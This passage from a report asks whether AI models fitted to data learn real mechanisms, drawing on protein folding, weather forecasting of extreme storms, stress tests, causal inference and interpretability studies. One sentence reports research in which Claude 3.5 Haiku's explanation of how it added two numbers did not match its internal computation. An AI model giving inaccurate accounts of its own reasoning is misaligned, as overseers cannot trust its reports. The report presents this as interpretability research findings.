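- The model follows the property reliably without memorising it.
- There are stable connections between the terms of the model and the parts of the thing.
- The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

Memorising is the bottom of the scale. Freeborn makes this precise by counting the length of a description. If D is the data and H a hypothesis about them, then H has found a real pattern only if

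L(H) + L(D given H) < L(D)

where L is the number of bits needed to write something down. A lookup table saves nothing, because it has to list every case. Compression is necessary but not sufficient, since a system can also compress its data by using a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

By this test, AlphaFold 2 does much more than memorise. If its 200 million predicted proteins average 300 amino acids, listing the position of one atom per amino acid would take 180 billion numbers, about 2,000 times as many as the network has parameters. The comparison is rough, because AlphaFold also needs large databases of sequences and some of its predictions are wrong. Still, a table of the structures in its training data could not have produced those predictions.

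Freeborn expects such understanding to be "fractured": a network works reliably in separate regions, but no small set of principles covers them all. The evidence on co-folding models fits this well. AlphaFold 3 can place an unfamiliar molecule within an ångström of its true position, but can also leave ATP in a pocket full of obstacles. A model that had learned the general laws of attraction and repulsion would be unlikely to do both.

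The account's weakness is that it would fit many mixtures of success and failure. To be useful, it would have to predict where the fractures lie, for instance that a model will fail on changes that never appear in the evolutionary record. Freeborn also deliberately leaves causal mechanisms out of the definition. Someone who thinks that understanding folding means knowing what causes it could accept everything Freeborn says about AlphaFold and still deny that AlphaFold understands folding.

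### Solutions that nobody can follow

Some physicists fear that their field will face a worse form of AlphaFold's problem. Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who researches applications of AI to physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand, probably soon. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and thinks it unacceptable because, he says, the goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises these views from an extract of a book by the journalist Grace Huckins.

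Biologists can use a protein structure without knowing how AlphaFold predicted it, but a physicist given a correct formula without an explanation may have little of what they wanted. This worry has become more pressing as AI has improved. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of unpublished research problems that each take a leading physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. Physicists can at least check and study the steps a language model writes out, but a network that predicts a material's behaviour from its composition gives them nothing comparable to read.

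Krenn thinks other tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage. Krenn's earlier work is an encouraging precedent. In 2016 Krenn and colleagues published MELVIN, a program that designs optical experiments. One of its designs puzzled them at first, but when they worked out why it succeeded, they found a principle they could apply to a whole family of new experiments.

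Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is trying to make this kind of learning deliberate. Kim and colleagues worked with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any person. They looked for patterns in its internal activations that corresponded to chess ideas, and discarded those that already appeared in human games or that a weaker network could not learn from examples. They then tested four top grandmasters in three stages:

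1. The grandmasters solved puzzles based on an idea, without any help.
2. They studied AlphaZero's own solutions to puzzles of the same kind.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same idea.

All four improved. Their comments suggested some conscious grasp of the ideas, though it is hard to judge how complete it was. With four people and no comparison group, the study can't show how much of the gain came from AlphaZero's ideas and how much from practice with that kind of puzzle.

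Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, and found that the quality of their play improved markedly after computer programs surpassed them in 2016. Players may have memorised some of the new moves without knowing why they work, but their play also became more original, which is harder to explain by copying alone.

Huckins points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists want to be able to explain their methods to their colleagues. Proteins may come closer than most subjects to providing such puzzles. A teacher could show biologists a structure, change one amino acid and ask how the shape will change, and a laboratory could check the answer. But the lessons could be no more accurate than the model. Grandmasters have good reason to study AlphaZero's moves because those moves win games,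 whereas AlphaFold 3 is still unreliable about the effects of mutations, and biologists who learned that subject from it would pick up its mistakes.

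## Tests that tell a good fit from knowledge of the mechanism

A test on held-out data shows whether a model predicts well for cases like those in its training data, provided that the answers have not leaked, as they had in the civil war studies. It can't show whether the model represents the mechanism, because two models that work very differently can get the same score. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the conditions, the range of the training data or the system itself, or look inside the model. Any of these tests can pass a model that merely fits well or fail one that has captured something real.

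### Stress tests on retrained copies

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same model many times, changing only an arbitrary setting such as the random starting values of some parameters. They checked that the copies did about equally well on held-out data, then gave them a stress test, a set of inputs designed to show how a model behaves outside its usual conditions. If the copies behave differently on the stress test, the training data did not determine the behaviour it measures. They call this underspecification, which is the same problem as underdetermination, with fitted models in place of mechanisms.

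In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. On ordinary photographs, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the distorted ones. The researchers also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of these copies gave equally reliable probabilities for the four types of camera in the training data, but their reliability clearly differed for a fifth type.

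Simple models have the same problem. People tend to inherit some genetic variants together, so any of them can stand in for the others in a formula that predicts a trait, like the two interchangeable variables in Breiman's hepatitis data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear formulas for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of stand-ins. The formulas were about equally accurate for British people whose data had not been used to fit them. For people the study classed as "non-British", accuracy varied far more from formula to formula, and the rank correlation between a formula's accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135.

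Stress tests can also compare a model's performance across groups within the test data, or change a single input and check whether the prediction changes as it should. Researchers did the latter when they altered binding sites in proteins and when they changed the instructions given to Centaur.

Agreement among copies of a model is weaker evidence than it seems, because the copies can all share a fault. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the best predictor of the recorded data is wrong for the intended use. In those cases, every copy is likely to have the same fault. One skin cancer classifier, for example, relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious moles. Similarly, fifty copies of the pneumonia network would probably all have rated patients with asthma as safe, so a researcher who checked only for agreement would have missed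 the fault. Exposing it would have required a stress test on patients who had received different care.

Stress tests can also fail a model unfairly if the tester is wrong about what the answer should be for the changed input. ATP may in fact stay in a pocket lined with glycine, and a person who has been ignoring an instruction will probably keep ignoring it after it changes.

### Withholding the strongest storms

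A model that has learned a mechanism from mild cases should be able to predict severe ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this with FourCastNet, a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts it six hours later, over and over. They trained it on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2015, and removed different parts of the record:

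| What they removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong cyclones | About the same |
| The quarter that contained tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5 | Storms stalled or weakened |
| Only the strong cyclones of one ocean basin | Much better than with all strong cyclones removed, but not as good as with the full data |

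Sun and colleagues trained five copies for each data set, 25 in all (the last row covers two basins), and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. The training data without strong cyclones contained no tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals, and Category 5 meant below 970. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all forecasts from the first two versions went below 970, about a day late. All forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and never going below 980. When they started that version from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

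The version trained on a randomly reduced data set shows that the failure didn't come from having less data. The standard scores did not reveal the failure, because every version forecast global weather and weaker cyclones about equally well. The training data still contained low pressures in storms outside the tropics, which get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. These examples did not help, probably because tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat released by condensing water and have a different relationship between wind and pressure.

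Passing the test would not have proved that the model had learned the physics. Above the lowest layer of air, a cyclone's winds approximately satisfy

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V

where Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the speed of the wind around the centre, g is gravity and f depends on the earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward effect of the air's circling and of the earth's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when FourCastNet had trained on all the data. So it could forecast strong cyclones fairly well while getting a basic relation between their winds and pressures wrong.

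A model can also pass by learning from similar extreme events elsewhere. In April 2024 a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where the maximum in the training data was 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) argue that the models had learned from similar storms elsewhere, some with even more rain. When they trained GraphCast further on data with the rain from such storms outside Dubai capped at 30 mm, its forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 mm, although it still predicted the storm's winds and pressure well.

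This supports their explanation but doesn't establish it. In the cyclone experiment the researchers removed the strong storms, but here they kept them but gave them false rainfall figures. A model that had learned a general rule linking moist air to rain would also have done worse after training on examples in which recorded rainfall never exceeded 30 mm.

### How a test on extremes can be unfair

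Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (April 2026) reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that a leading physics-based model still beat several AI models when weather records fell. This may be partly because of how researchers select cases. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40 degrees, and the record is 39. The single forecast that minimizes average squared error is 38. If researchers look only at days when the record fell, the temperature was always 40, so this ideal forecast was always 2 degrees too low. A model that gives probabilities can avoid the problem by forecasting a one-in-three chance of a record.

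Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI models that each produce many possible forecasts. They scored every case, so false alarms counted as well as missed records. For heat and cold records set in 2022, the AI models beat the leading physics-based ensemble at nearly every lead time from two to ten days. Their advantage for heat grew as records were broken by wider margins, partly because the physics-based system forecast too many extreme records. Their advantage for wind shrank as the margins widened. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reached the same conclusion about heat and confirmed it with measurements from weather stations.

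Cyclone forecasts have improved too. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI model FGN predicted cyclone positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared. It underestimated the strongest winds. Google's specialised cyclone model, live since June 2025, also beats leading physics-based models on intensity, according to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*.

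These results show that AI models can forecast extremes but don't repeat the withheld-storm experiment. The newer models trained on decades of weather that included strong cyclones, and a local heat record may be an ordinary temperature elsewhere. Chalumeau and colleagues write that the results "establish forecast skill without identifying the physical mechanisms learned".

### Setting a variable from outside

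The causal hierarchy theorem, mentioned early in this report, explains why more data of the same kind can't settle what would happen after an intervention. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) shows that for almost any system, there is another that would produce exactly the same observations but respond differently to some intervention. "Almost any" means that a system picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. Similarly, experimental results almost never settle every counterfactual question, that is, every question about what would have happened if something had been different.

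Two lamps make the point. Each is on half the time, and they agree 80% of the time. Perhaps lamp A controls lamp B, which copies it with 80% reliability. Perhaps B controls A in the same way. Or perhaps a hidden timer controls both, and A always follows it while B follows it 80% of the time. An experimenter who sets one lamp by tossing a coin would see these rates of agreement:

| How the lamps work | Agreement in the records | After setting A | After setting B |
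|---|---|---|---|
| A controls B | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| B controls A | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| A hidden timer controls both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

A model fitted to a million records would predict B from A correctly 80% of the time in all three cases, and ten million records would not help. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, for one family of systems, the information still missing after unlimited observation grows with the square of the number of variables.

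Bareinboim and colleagues give an invented medical example in which the records are misleading. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps them and harms everyone else. Most resistant patients also have high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients who have it. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But only 25% would survive if everyone were given the drug, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The doctors were choosing well, which made the drug look good for patients in general.

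Causal knowledge is still possible under the theorem, but observations must be combined with assumptions or another kind of data. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, point out that students who spend the least time on their problem sets tend to get the highest grades. Few teachers would advise a struggling student to do less work, because they know that able students finish sooner. This knowledge comes from outside the records, and an experiment could also supply it.

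### Comparing predictions with trials

Researchers can directly check a prediction of a treatment's effect, made from records, by comparing it with the result of a randomised trial. The economist Robert LaLonde (1986) did this with an American programme that gave work experience to randomly chosen people who had trouble finding jobs. The trial showed that the programme raised men's annual earnings by about $900. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with men from a national survey. The programme now appeared to have lowered earnings by more than $15,000, mainly because the men in the survey had been far better off to begin with. Many standard statistical adjustments still failed to reproduce the trial's result.

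More careful methods do better. Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) used American insurance records to estimate the results of 32 drug trials, choosing patients and comparisons to imitate each trial. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the trials' results, rising to 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely and falling to 0.53 for the other 16. Some of the disagreement therefore came from differences in patients, doses or outcomes, so a method can fail this test because the trial tested something different.

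Language models have passed a version of the test. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to simulate participants' answers in 70 American survey experiments on how people respond to different messages. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a language model's training text contains reports of experiments and people's beliefs about causes, so it is not a record of passive observation. As with Google Flu Trends, though, a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted effects were the right size.

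Posner and colleagues cite a cell biology study in which large models trained on gene activity had not yet beaten simpler baselines at predicting how cells respond when researchers disturb a gene. AI weather models did better on a comparable test. Sun and colleagues report that Hakim and Masanam made small local changes to a simulated atmosphere, unlike any pattern in the training data, and found that AI models could predict how the atmosphere would respond.

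Correctly predicting an intervention's average effect is evidence that a model has the causation right for that intervention, but not that it has the mechanism right or would predict correctly for a particular patient.

### Looking inside a network

Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2023) studied how a small transformer learned modular addition, in which one adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but got nearly all the others wrong. After thousands more passes through the same examples, it began to get almost all the others right too.

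By studying the parameters and activations, they found that the network treated the numbers as positions on a clock face:

1. It turns each number a into a pair of values, cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), where ω = 2πk/113. The whole number k sets how far each step goes around the circle.
2. It combines the pairs for a and b using the identities taught in school, such as cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)·cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)·sin(ωb).
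3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(ω(a + b − c)), which has its highest value, 1, when c is the right remainder.

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. For 8 + 7, the angles of 240 and 210 degrees add up to 450, which is the same as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. With 113 positions, the wrong answer next to the right one scores 0.998 when k is 1, which is hard to tell from the right answer's score of 1. When k is 52, it scores −0.97. The network adds up the scores for several values of k, so the right answer stands out.

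Nanda and colleagues observed the pattern and then tested their account by intervening on the network. Its performance collapsed when they removed the few wave components that mattered according to their account, and its predictions improved when they removed the rest. The linear readouts of the orbit transformer involved no such intervention.

Their result shows that curve fitting can produce a compact algorithm that gives correct answers far beyond the examples. Nobody had programmed the identities into the network. The conditions were favourable, though, because the task has an exact rule with no noise and the researchers knew the rule before they looked. Even under these conditions, perfect accuracy did not determine the algorithm. Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2023) later trained slightly different networks on the same task and found that some used another algorithm, which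 the researchers named the pizza.

Researchers who examine a model's internals can wrongly credit it with knowledge if they find information that the model never uses. They can also miss knowledge that the model has if they look for it in the wrong form. The inductive bias probe, for instance, tested a transformer for Newton's quantities, but the transformer may have encoded Kepler's ellipses.

Researchers now apply this approach to much larger models, with partial success. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit exactly. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the 1. So a model's own explanation is poor evidence of how it reached an answer. The researchers reported that their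 method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Posner and colleagues raise a more basic limit, which is that these methods explain the model, and the world may work differently. If a network has learned only which genes are active together, even a perfect explanation of the network will describe only those patterns. Looking inside a model is most useful when it produces a hypothesis that scientists can test on the real system.

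### What a competent agent must contain

Jonathan Richens, David Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent (a system that chooses actions to reach goals) can perform well only if it has a model of its environment. If the agent does nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of long tasks, an observer can work out from its choices alone how likely each action is to lead to each result.

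Suppose a robot can push a stuck door, which opens 70% of the time. Before 100 attempts, the observer offers it two goals: to have the door open at most k times, or more than k times. A competent robot picks "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when it is large, and it switches when k is about 70. The observer can read the probability of 0.7 from the switching point. The theorem limits the error:

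|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here p is the true probability, n is the length of the goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For p = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.05 when n is 201, but it can be as large as 0.65 when n is 2, a limit so loose that it is nearly useless.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The agent must also do well on every goal in a broad family, not just on average. Richens and colleagues prove that the result fails for agents that optimize only for the next step, since their choices need not reveal these probabilities. This fits the orbit and Othello results, although those networks predicted sequences rather than choosing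 actions.

An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) is closer to the idea of a mechanism. They proved that a decision-maker that does nearly as well as possible after any of a large set of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. They assume that the decision-maker knows which intervention has taken place and that its decision doesn't affect the other variables that matter. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because success under all those interventions is evidence about their effects.

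These theorems are hard to use as tests because nobody can try every goal or every intervention. An agent might pass a thousand tasks using a collection of narrow skills and fail on the next one. Another agent might have an accurate model but fail because it plans badly. In the 2025 theorem, "contains" means only that someone can compute the probabilities from the agent's choices. The theorem doesn't show that anything inside the agent is organised like the parts of the system, or that its users understand it.

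### Models that AI systems write

An AI system can also write down a mechanism as equations or a program, which people can then read and test. AI systems already write explicit models, as in the DiscoverPhysics study and Google's flu forecasting. Posner and colleagues propose going further by building networks out of reusable mechanisms, each consisting of some entities and a function that describes how they change, but they have not yet tested such a system.

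A program can be readable without describing the mechanism. A system that keeps whichever program forecasts best is selecting by fit, and the program it keeps may be a regression written in code. With Centaur's help, researchers found a readable formula for choosing between products, but it could represent two different ways of thinking.

Checking is straightforward when the right answer is available. Digital Watch's *Anthropic outlines AI agent workflows for scientific computing* reports that Anthropic has described AI agents that write scientific software over several days using a test oracle, a trusted source of correct results. This works for rewriting a program whose answers scientists already know. For new theories, researchers can use simulated worlds with invented laws, as in DiscoverPhysics, so that a language model can't simply recite a law from a textbook. A strict comparison of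 formulas can still fail a correct answer if it is written in an unfamiliar but equivalent form.

Scientists don't know the true mechanism of a real system, but they can check parts of the model separately. For example, an AI system that wrote an SIR model from early case counts could describe either of the two diseases compared earlier, and doctors could find out which was right by following patients. Scientists can also have the system generate many models that fit equally well, then run the experiment for which the models' predictions differ most. Neither check would expose an error that all the models share, such as the assumption that everyone mixes evenly.

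### Matching the tests to the cases

Different tests suit different cases, partly because researchers can intervene on a network or a protein but not on a star. The table gives the most useful test for each case and its result, or what it would require:

| Case | Most useful test | Result, or what it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary orbits | Change the activations that encode the force and see whether the next position moves correctly | The orbit studies found information about the force but did not run this test in their main experiments |
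| AIDS in 1990 | Measure part of the mechanism separately | Surveys found about a million infected people, five times the projected total of AIDS cases |
| COVID-19 | Compare predictions before and after restrictions change | The early fitted curve had no variable for ending restrictions |
| Google Flu Trends | Stress test outside the normal flu season | The 2009 pandemic showed that the model had relied on winter searches |
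| Pneumonia | Give the predictions to randomly chosen doctors and compare how patients fare | The Pittsburgh team proposed this in 1997 but never tried the neural network on patients |
| Life outcomes | Randomised trial of a change such as extra income | Held-out data showed weak prediction, which does not settle what causes the outcomes |
| Civil wars | Forecast later years with no leaked information | After researchers removed the leaks, the complex models' advantage largely disappeared |
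| Centaur | Change the task, and let the model play alone | It relied partly on people's earlier choices, and its own play matched people's in some tasks but not others |
| Protein structures | Alter the binding site, then measure the altered protein in a laboratory | Models often left the molecule in place, but the comparison was with simulations, not laboratory measurements |
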